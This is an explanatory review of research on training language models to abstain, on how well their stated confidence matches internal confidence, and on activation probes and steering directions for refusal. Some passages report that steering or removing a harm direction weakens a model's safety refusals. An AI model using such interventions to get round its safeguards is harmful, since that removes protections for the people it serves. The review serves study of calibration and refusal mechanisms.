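Training a model to adjust to a stated penalty for wrong answers is hard. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems, each stating a penalty from 0 to 10. Its rate of declining changed by only 8 percentage points over that range, compared with 34 for versions trained separately for different penalties. A model can earn a reasonable reward by behaving as if the penalty were always average, and training seems to have settled near that solution. A version trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better than this model.

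### What companies disclose

Companies publish much more about how they want their models to behave than about how they train them. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer, but that ranking doesn't show what reward a model receives in training for declining to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues note that developers of leading reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, say they use reinforcement learning but don't document the reward functions.

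Meta's description of knowledge probing is unusually specific. Some of the researchers behind TruthRL work at Meta, but their paper reports experiments and isn't evidence that Meta trains its products this way. For commercial chatbots, outsiders usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from supervised examples, a reward, an instruction or a filter outside the model. They also can't measure how many right answers a model lost by learning to decline without a version of the same model that hadn't learned to.

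### The price of each error avoided

The table gives right answers lost and errors avoided per hundred questions. "Reinforced hesitation" is Mohamadi and colleagues' method, and the two "Brier reward" rows come from their comparison with it.

| Method | Model and test | Compared with | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, four factual sets | Untrained model | 12.2 | 19.6 | 0.6 |
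| TruthRL | Same | Untrained model | 1.1 | 32.6 | 0.03 |
| TruthRL | Same | Model rewarded only for right answers | 5.7 | 42.8 | 0.1 |
| Reward of 0.3 for declining | Qwen-3-4B, medical exam | Untrained model | 17.4 | 17.0 | 1.0 |
| Reinforced hesitation, λ = 1 | Qwen3-1.7B, medical exam | λ = 0 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 0.6 |
| Reinforced hesitation, λ = 1 | Qwen3.5-4B, mathematics | λ = 0 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
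| Reinforced hesitation, λ = 10 | Same | λ = 0 | 25.6 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Brier reward, threshold 50% | Same | No threshold | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Brier reward, threshold 91% | Same | No threshold | 46.0 | 8.7 | 5.3 |

When both start from the untrained Llama model, R-Tuning and TruthRL can be compared directly, and TruthRL loses far fewer right answers for each error it removes. The four mathematics rows can also be compared with each other, since they share a model and a test. Comparisons between the factual, medical and mathematics tests mean little, because a model that starts with 53 errors per hundred has many more easy ones to remove than a model that starts with 11. Using an untrained baseline also makes reinforcement learning look better than it is, because the training improves the model's answers too, and this offsets some of the right answers lost to declining.

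## Does the confidence a model states match its internal confidence?

A reward based on the Brier score trains a model to state confidence levels that match how often it is right. A developer could instead check whether the stated levels match the model's internal confidence, as estimated from its token probabilities, repeated samples or activations. Papers often treat these two kinds of match as one, but a model's stated confidence can match its accuracy well and its internal confidence badly, or the reverse.

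### Accurate confidence and faithful confidence

A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it on every run and state it as certain. Its stated confidence is then faithful to its internal confidence, but the answer is wrong. A model that often does this is badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues (2026), who argue for hedging, call such errors "honest mistakes".

A model's stated confidence can also be calibrated without matching its internal confidence. Suppose a model's internal confidence is 90% on half its questions and 30% on the other half, and it gets 90% and 30% of them right, respectively. If it states 60% confidence every time, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of its answers are right. But every stated number is 30 points away from its internal confidence, and the user can't tell which answers the model is more confident in.

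When a model faithfully reports its internal confidence, the stated confidence is only as well calibrated as the internal confidence. Internal confidence is often too high after post-training, and faithful reporting then passes that overconfidence on to the user.

### Teaching models to state a number

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to follow each answer with a confidence level such as "61%" or "medium". They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, with GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question as the target confidence. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic.

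On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the model's stated numerical confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). Stating confidence in words worked about as well as stating it in numbers.

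The targets measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question, not its internal confidence in each answer. Lin and colleagues point out that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication, even if it was sure of that particular answer. They also note that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share. They think this is unlikely here, because GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic differ from people's. Even if GPT-3 wasn't copying people, it could have learned which types of question it tends to get wrong without sensing its doubt about each answer.

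Kadavath and colleagues found in the same year that large models could judge their own answers, and that this ability improved with size, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They also asked whether a model trained to predict whether it knows an answer learns about itself or only about which questions are hard. To test this, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each model was only modestly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so much of what such a model learns may be how hard questions are in general.

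### Asking for a number after human feedback

The most widely used chatbots of 2023 were trained on human feedback, which tends to distort a model's probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models could state their confidence instead. For ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2, it compared the stated confidence with the share of ten samples that gave the same answer.

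Stated confidence was often more accurate than confidence measured by agreement between samples. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for agreement between samples. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the errors were 0.350 and 0.445. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with its own probability, cut the error on TruthfulQA to 0.198, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives.

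These results support using stated confidence to judge whether an answer is correct, but they also show that it didn't match the confidence measured by sampling. If the two had matched for every answer, their calibration errors would have been the same.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and was well above the models' accuracy. The paper suggests that models may be copying how people talk about confidence. Methods based on the models' probabilities were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison. The overconfidence is compatible with what Tian and colleagues found, since a stated number can be closer to the truth than agreement between samples and still be much too high.

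### Scoring the wording against repeated samples

None of these studies directly measured whether a model's everyday wording matches its internal confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed measuring this by giving each claim in a reply two scores between 0 and 1.

*Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim judging only from the wording. A language model, Gemini Ultra, acts as the reader. *Confidence* comes from asking the question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the claim. If 4 of the 20 do, confidence is 0.8. Then

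faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average covers all claims in the reply. Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." If the judge scores the two claims at 1.0 and 0.5, and the samples give confidences of 1.0 and 0.8, the differences are 0 and 0.3, so faithfulness is 0.85. The measure penalises needless hedges as well as missing ones.

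A simple average over many questions would give a confident model a high score even if it never adjusted its wording. For example, a model that never hedges and has an average internal confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten ranges of confidence and weight each range equally, which gives a model that never hedges a score of about 0.5.

Researchers tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on factual questions with a single right answer, and scored how well the confidence each model stated matched its internal confidence. Without special instructions, no model hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When told to hedge if unsure, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on questions about obscure people and things, but only 0.59 on questions that real users had asked. GPT-4's best score was 0.63. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently,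 and often didn't hedge when their answers varied from one attempt to the next.

The scores are less impressive than a baseline of 0.5 suggests. Yona and colleagues write that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5, but this is true only if the model chooses at random between complete certainty and none. A model that picks any level between 0 and 1 with equal chance scores about 0.67. A model that sounds 50% sure of every answer scores 0.75, because confidence is on average 0.25 away from 0.5 when every confidence range has equal weight. Gemini Ultra's 0.70 is therefore lower than the score for giving the same uninformative hedge with every answer. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence better shows whether a model hedges the right answers, and the researchers describe it as weak.

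### A wider test and a better judge

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to 16 models and ten question sets, including mathematics and science. Without special instructions, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions raised them to between 0.50 and 0.62, still below 0.75. For most models, decisiveness had little correlation with confidence.

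They also checked the language model that judges how decisive the wording is. They added hedges to 300 answers and compared the judge's scores with how decisive people find those phrases. Scores from the 2024 judge and prompt had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings. A new prompt with a newer judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.67. The 2024 scores for hedged answers are therefore unreliable, but the finding that models don't hedge unless told to doesn't depend on the judge's finer distinctions.

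Liu and colleagues report 32 correlations between faithfulness and two measures of how well internal confidence matched the truth. They conclude that faithfulness and calibration are separate because the correlations were mostly weak, but half are larger than 0.25 in size. Most point to higher faithfulness where internal confidence was less accurate, so a company can't assume that improving one will improve the other.

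They also tried a prompt that improves calibration by making the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before answering. In their tests, it lowered faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. Without special instructions, two models scored 0.00 on one set of questions. Scores this low are suspicious because a model that used the same level of decisiveness for every answer would score at least 0.5 if every range of confidence contained some answers. The models may have sounded more decisive when they were less confident, or some ranges may have been empty, in which case the result depends on how the calculation treats empty ranges.

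The researchers' remedy, also called MetaFaith, is a set of prompts that tell the model to reflect on its confidence and express it. These prompts raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and people preferred the replies to those from a simple hedging prompt 83% of the time. A higher faithfulness score could come from better-placed hedges or just from more of them, since hedging everything also scores well.

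### Hesitation in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long workings full of phrases like "wait" and "maybe". In June 2026, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this hesitation reflects internal confidence. They compared the wording of each step of the reasoning with three estimates of the model's confidence in that step:

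- DeepConf uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens.
- RCC combines token probabilities with activations and carries confidence forward from earlier steps.
- Resampling restarts the model just before a step, ten times, and counts how many continuations are consistent with what it originally wrote.

The study covers seven models and five sets of questions, including competition mathematics, law and graduate-level science. The table gives averages for two of the models.

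| | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Confidence, DeepConf | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Confidence, RCC | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Confidence, resampling | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness, DeepConf | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness, RCC | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness, resampling | 0.66 | 0.67 |

These scores are higher than those from 2024, but Gani and colleagues changed the calculation. To avoid empty ranges, they average only over the range of confidence that a model uses, which makes a high score easier to get. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, wording that always conveys a confidence of 0.75 would score about 0.93. A score of 0.78 therefore doesn't prove that a model adjusts its wording to its internal confidence.

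The three estimates also give different results for how closely the wording follows confidence. Averaged over whole reasoning traces, the correlation is 0.63 with DeepConf and 0.10 with resampling. DeepConf's correlation may be higher partly because DeepConf depends on the wording itself, since a hesitant phrase can be less predictable than a plain one. Resampling measures whether the model would take the same step again, which is closer to what a user would want to know. Nobody has shown that either measures the model's "real" confidence, so anyone who claims that a model's wording is faithful needs to specify which estimate it is faithful to.

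The scale is partly arbitrary too. Raw DeepConf scores have no upper limit, so the researchers divide them by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw score of 6 becomes 0.75, but dividing by 10 would make it 0.60. That would change the faithfulness scores even though the model and its wording stayed the same. A correlation based on the order of the scores would hardly change.

One result shows how far faithfulness can be from accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1-8B got 6% of the questions right. Its wording averaged 0.68 on decisiveness and its internal confidence between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the estimate. On average, then, the model sounded about as sure as it was, and both figures were far above its accuracy. (The comparison is rough, because the confidence is for individual steps, and a failed solution can contain many sound ones.)

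### Does reasoning training help?

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with confidence and faithfulness measured by RCC.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
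|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions sounded much less sure, although their internal confidence had risen slightly. They had probably learned DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style without its uncertainty. Some of the hesitant phrases, such as "maybe try substitution", may propose a next step rather than express doubt about the answer.

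Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes faithfulness worse, but another of their comparisons suggests that this depends on the training. They compared Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with a version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. The DeepSeek version was more faithful by the DeepConf measure, scoring about 0.79 on both expert and legal questions, against 0.55 and 0.59 for Qwen3-8B. It sounded more confident than Qwen3-8B but had lower internal confidence, which brought its stated and internal confidence closer together. Prompts that improve faithfulness in ordinary models had almost no effect on faithfulness in the reasoning models, although they raised accuracy.

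*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions on six sets of questions. After answering, each model chose one of ten confidence levels, such as "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination.

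The gains were larger for calibration than for AUROC. On trivia questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning had a calibration error of 0.04, against 0.13 for the ordinary version, but AUROC rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. The ordinary model stated 85% or 95% confidence for more than 80% of its answers. The reasoning model used a wider spread of confidence levels, though it rarely went below 55%.

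Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploring alternatives and backtracking. When they cut the reasoning short at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. Calibration got worse when they removed the alternatives and corrections from the text. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when shown examples of this kind of reasoning.

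Yoon and colleagues compare a model's final confidence rating with whether its answer is correct, while Gani and colleagues compare the wording of its reasoning with its internal confidence. A model could hesitate throughout its reasoning and still give a well-calibrated number. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite Yoon and colleagues' 2025 result as encouraging when they argue that faithful hedging is achievable. That result is good evidence that reasoning makes stated numbers more accurate, but it doesn't show that those numbers match what the model would say if asked again.

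### A small model that is nearly always sure

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. He registered the method and the rules for judging the result in advance, so he could not choose the most flattering analysis later.

Before the repair, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but got only 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.55, barely better than chance, while a measure based on first-token probabilities reached 0.70 and the best of several probes of its activations reached 0.84. The model's internal signals therefore contained usable information about which answers were right, but its stated confidence reflected almost none of it.

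Cacioli asked the model each of 2,000 other trivia questions ten times and counted the right answers. He turned the counts into target confidences, from 5% for none right to 95% for ten right, and fine-tuned the model to state them. To avoid teaching it false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right, as his registered plan specified. Nearly all of those had high targets, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question. AUROC fell to 0.51 and accuracy to 49.6%, and the plan's rules required him to stop.

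He then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not preregistered. AUROC rose to 0.77. A control version trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.50, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from learning the format.

The repaired model stated almost only two confidence levels. It stated 5% on 494 questions and was right on 22.3% of them, and it stated 95% on 498 and was right on 77.1%. Both levels were too extreme by 17 or 18 points. A developer could correct them, but the model's stated confidence still wouldn't distinguish a fairly sure answer from a very sure one. Accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence.

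Despite the study's title, Cacioli trained the model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, not the agreement between its samples. The targets depended on how many of ten sampled answers were right, which can only be counted with an answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, it was perfectly consistent, but its target was 5%. The ten samples had an AUROC of 0.999 because knowing how many of them were right makes it easy to predict whether another answer will be. An ordinary user, who has no answer key, could not use this signal.

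The experiment used one model and one training run for each version, so its details may not carry over. Cacioli writes that his earlier work found uninformative stated confidence in seven leading models too. Other results suggest the problem shrinks with stronger models and depends on how the tester asks. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang had models reason before answering and stating their confidence as a number. On trivia, the small Qwen3-4B had a calibration error of 0.48, almost as bad as if it had claimed certainty every time, but its AUROC was 0.74. GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.79. Near-constant certainty in a small model is therefore a poor guide to how today's leading models behave, since they are well ahead of GPT-5-mini.

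### Numbers, phrases and repeated samples

Wang and Zhang also compared ways of getting a confidence score from a model without access to its internals. The table averages their results for four models on three sets of open questions.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One reply with a number | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| One reply with a phrase | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| One reply dividing 100% among several answers | 0.77 | 0.14 |
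| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Contradictions among five samples | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Five replies with numbers, combined | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Five replies with phrases, combined | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Five replies dividing 100%, combined | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Phrases did worst on average, though only slightly worse than plain numbers. Making the model divide its confidence among several possible answers, including "none of the above", helped more. In a single reply, this did about as well as comparing five samples, with much less computation.

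If a developer can generate five replies, asking the model for its confidence in each works better than only checking whether the answers agree. Stated confidence therefore contains some information that agreement doesn't. The methods that did best overall combined several signals. DiNCo, for example, averages the agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence, which it reduces if the model also gives high confidence to competing answers. Calibration errors for the sampling methods are less certain than the AUROCs, because the researchers often had to use a small set of marked answers to convert the raw scores into probabilities.

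Sampling more replies doesn't always improve calibration. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, and a single stated confidence score had a calibration error of 0.01. Combining five replies raised the error to 0.11, because a few stray answers pulled confidence below the model's accuracy.

How well phrases convey a model's confidence depends heavily on how they are converted into numbers. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 choose from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". On TruthfulQA, calibration error was 0.241 when they took each phrase's value from a survey of 123 people, and 0.082 when they used GPT-4's own accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions. The phrases contained useful information, but GPT-4 didn't use them as people do. A developer can use marked answers to work out how often the model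 is right when it says "likely", but a user will assume the word has its ordinary meaning.

Tian and colleagues conclude that numbers work at least as well as words. That was true of GPT-4 when it gave four guesses, each with a number. When it gave only one guess, phrases converted to numbers using the survey had lower calibration error on two of the three tests.

Most researchers in this area ask the model to state its confidence, usually as a number, but chatbots mostly hedge in ordinary prose, and OpenAI discourages percentages by default. Even in tests of phrases, the model picks from a fixed list, which is easier than deciding unprompted whether a date in the middle of a paragraph needs "I think". In the 2024 and 2025 studies of faithfulness, which did examine ordinary prose, models seldom hedged unless told to. Good results for numbers therefore show that a model can give useful confidence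 estimates when asked, but not that its everyday wording conveys them. A company could base the wording on the numbers by having the model privately estimate its confidence and then choose the matching phrase from a fixed scale.

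## What happens inside a model when it declines or overstates its confidence?

A model's stated confidence can be near-total for every answer even when its activations separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, as Cacioli found with Gemma 3 4B. To explain gaps like this, researchers examine what the model computes between the question and the reply, then change parts of that computation to see whether the reply changes.

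### Reading activations and changing them

A probe scores a question by how far the model's activations lie along some direction, such as the one that separates right answers from wrong ones. The individual numbers in the activations are harder to interpret because each is usually part of many unrelated patterns. Researchers therefore also train a second network to rewrite the activations as a much larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as texts that mention athletes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replace parts of a model with this kind of network to trace which features strengthen or weaken others as the model produces a particular word.

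A probe finds only a correlation. To test for cause, researchers intervene while the model is running. They can steer it, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, or they can suppress or overwrite one component. If adding a direction makes the model decline questions it normally answers, that direction can affect declining. Showing that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use is harder, because the added signal may be much stronger than anything the model produces by itself.

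### A default that familiar names switch off

Anthropic applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, and reported that it declines by default (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). A group of "can't answer" features is active in almost any chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. Features for familiar people and topics suppress it, which lets the model answer.

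When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model replies "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. When the same model continues a text outside the chat format, it writes that Batkin plays pickleball. Declining by default is therefore a behaviour of the assistant that post-training produced.

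The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were only weakly active, but apparently enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined. Without any intervention, it had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous.

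Other interventions mostly fitted this account. When the question was about Batkin, activating the familiar-name features made the model name a seemingly random sport. When it was about Jordan, suppressing them sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and their detailed evidence comes from questions about four people.

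*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) supports this finding in a second model, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It found directions for known and unknown people and things. Steering along them made the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. A follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found that steering also worked in Arabic on a question the model gets wrong by placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The directions seem to indicate whether a name is familiar to the model, not whether the model's belief about it is true.

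This may be why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai. His name appears on many papers, but his birthday probably appears almost nowhere. Nobody has traced that error, though, and DeepSeek-V3 may work differently from Claude.

### Directions for ambiguity, ignorance and harm

Claude's "can't answer" features concern missing knowledge, but models also decline because a question is ambiguous or the answer could do harm. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for a direction corresponding to each of these three reasons, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers.

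They built pairs of questions that differ only in the part that gives a reason to decline:

| Reason to decline | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
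| Harm | Write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock | Write a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

For each reason, they averaged the activations over 64 questions of each type and subtracted one average from the other. They then added or subtracted the resulting direction while the model processed 128 new pairs. Directions from these matched pairs had larger effects than directions from unrelated sets of questions, which also differ in topic and style. Random directions had no clear effect.

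Steering worked best in the middle layers. For all three reasons to decline, subtracting a direction made the model decline less often when it should have. Adding a direction made it decline more of the ambiguous questions and more of those about invented things, but it already refused every harmful request without steering. One ambiguous question was when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The unsteered model credited Senator Robert Dole with a bill in 1940, when he was a teenager. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

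Adding a direction also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. Steering therefore changes how cautious the model is overall, and these results don't show that it helps a model choose the right questions to decline.

When Itai and colleagues changed the harm or missing-knowledge direction, it also affected declining for the other two reasons, while changing the ambiguity direction did not affect refusals of harmful requests. For example, subtracting the harm direction also made the model less cautious about facts. Asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, the unsteered model answered that it didn't recall any such character, but the steered one named an actress who doesn't exist.

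The overlap between the directions is small but unlikely to be chance. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. With a cosine of 0.19, pushing the activations 16 units along the harm direction also moves them about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction.

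Son, Kim and colleagues compared refusals from ignorance with refusals from caution in three other models and found a larger overlap. According to Itai and colleagues' summary of that work, the two directions shared a dominant component and differed mainly in the late layers. The size of the overlap may depend on the model and on how researchers build the pairs.

If the two kinds of refusal partly share a mechanism, a developer who changes one may change the other by accident. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could make it invent more facts, and training it to say "I don't know" less often when it could answer could weaken its safety refusals. Removing the harm direction from an open model to stop its refusals may also make it less truthful. These risks haven't been established for training, because the evidence comes from steering small models and training might avoid the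 shared component. But they are a good reason to test both kinds of refusal after changing either. Training a model to ask about ambiguous questions looks safer, since the ambiguity direction didn't affect refusals of harmful requests.

### A wrong answer and an unanswerable question

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether one confidence score can detect both wrong answers and questions that have no answer. He gave five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. He measured confidence from token probabilities and trained a probe to recognise unanswerable questions. The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 2B, each on a scale centred roughly on 0.

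| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and from answers to unanswerable questions, but it hardly distinguishes those last two groups. The probe can pick out unanswerable questions, but it gives right and wrong answers nearly the same score. This is only partly because its training labels put right and wrong answers together. When Wagner trained it without any wrongly answered questions, it still grouped them with the correctly answered ones.

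A model's activations also contain information about correctness, but a separate probe is needed to read it. That probe's AUROC was about 0.6 in the two smallest models and between 0.80 and 0.88 in the three larger ones.

Using both confidence and answerability scores can keep more right answers. Wagner set limits on how many unanswerable questions and how many wrong answers could get through. In the final test with Llama 3.1 8B, a threshold on confidence alone let through 5 of 16 right answers, and separate thresholds on confidence and answerability let through 12. Sixteen answers are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference is in the direction the table suggests.

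The unanswerable questions in SelfAware use different words from the answerable ones, which makes the probe's success there less impressive. Wagner trained a simple classifier on the words alone, without a language model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. He therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise.

| Signal | AUROC, SelfAware | AUROC, CREPE |
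|---|---|---|
| Classifier on token probabilities | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Classifier on the question's words | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe of activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe is much weaker on real questions, but it still outperforms everything else in the table. Token probabilities are nearly useless here, so the models answer questions with false premises about as fluently as sound ones.

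Telling a model to check for false premises doesn't fix this. Without that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises. With it, the model challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. When Wagner used the probe to decide which questions should get the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

He describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges. But by the usual definition, the share of challenges that target an actual false premise, precision rose from 56% to 75%. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE have a false premise, and at that rate precision would rise from 30% to 50%, so half of the challenged questions would still have no false premise.

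### Where the stated number comes from

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the activations that predict a model's accuracy with those that predict the confidence it states. They had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times to measure accuracy, and asked for a confidence rating in separate runs. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the activations tracked accuracy with a correlation of 0.80, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. Another direction tracked stated confidence, and the two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

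Two directions could be perpendicular even if the patterns around them overlap, so Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions. Removing the ten that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its predictive power. Information about accuracy therefore seems to be largely separate from information about stated confidence. This result describes the gap between accuracy and stated confidence more than it explains it, because if one hardly depends on the other, probes for the two are likely to point in different directions whatever the cause.

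The confidence direction affects the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along it moved average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. A direction taken from the base model also lowered the chat version's stated confidence, from 88% to 39%, so post-training evidently hadn't erased it.

Miao and Ungar used this to correct the stated numbers. A probe estimates the chance that the model will solve a problem, and the system then steers the model by the amount that should make it state that chance. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 35 points to 3 for Mistral 7B, from 15 to 4 for Llama and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. But the probe, which was trained on marked answers, supplies the number rather than the model, so a developer could give users the same information by displaying the probe's estimate.

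They also compared the average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, a different method from the probes. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, the prompt they print asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so its reasoning can't have caused the change, although the instruction to solve the problem may have.

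According to Cacioli's summary, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model computes a confidence value while it answers, stores it next to the answer and retrieves it when a user asks. The stored value reflects more than the token probabilities. These findings would fit a separate process for stated confidence.

### Components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two 3-billion-parameter models for the parts that raise stated confidence. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the right one and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed.

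A small part of each model accounted for most of its preference for high numbers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers picked out 3,000 of about 528,000 connections between components. Cutting them removed 75% to 79% of that preference. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and the important components were largely the same across three sets of questions.

To find these components, Zhao and colleagues used only cases in which inserting the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. In these cases the model is more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one, as in an honest mistake. The components may therefore respond to whether an answer is the one the model would give. The researchers' own checks also suggest this, since the components responded to the answer in the conversation largely regardless of whether it was correct. This would also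 fit Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own.

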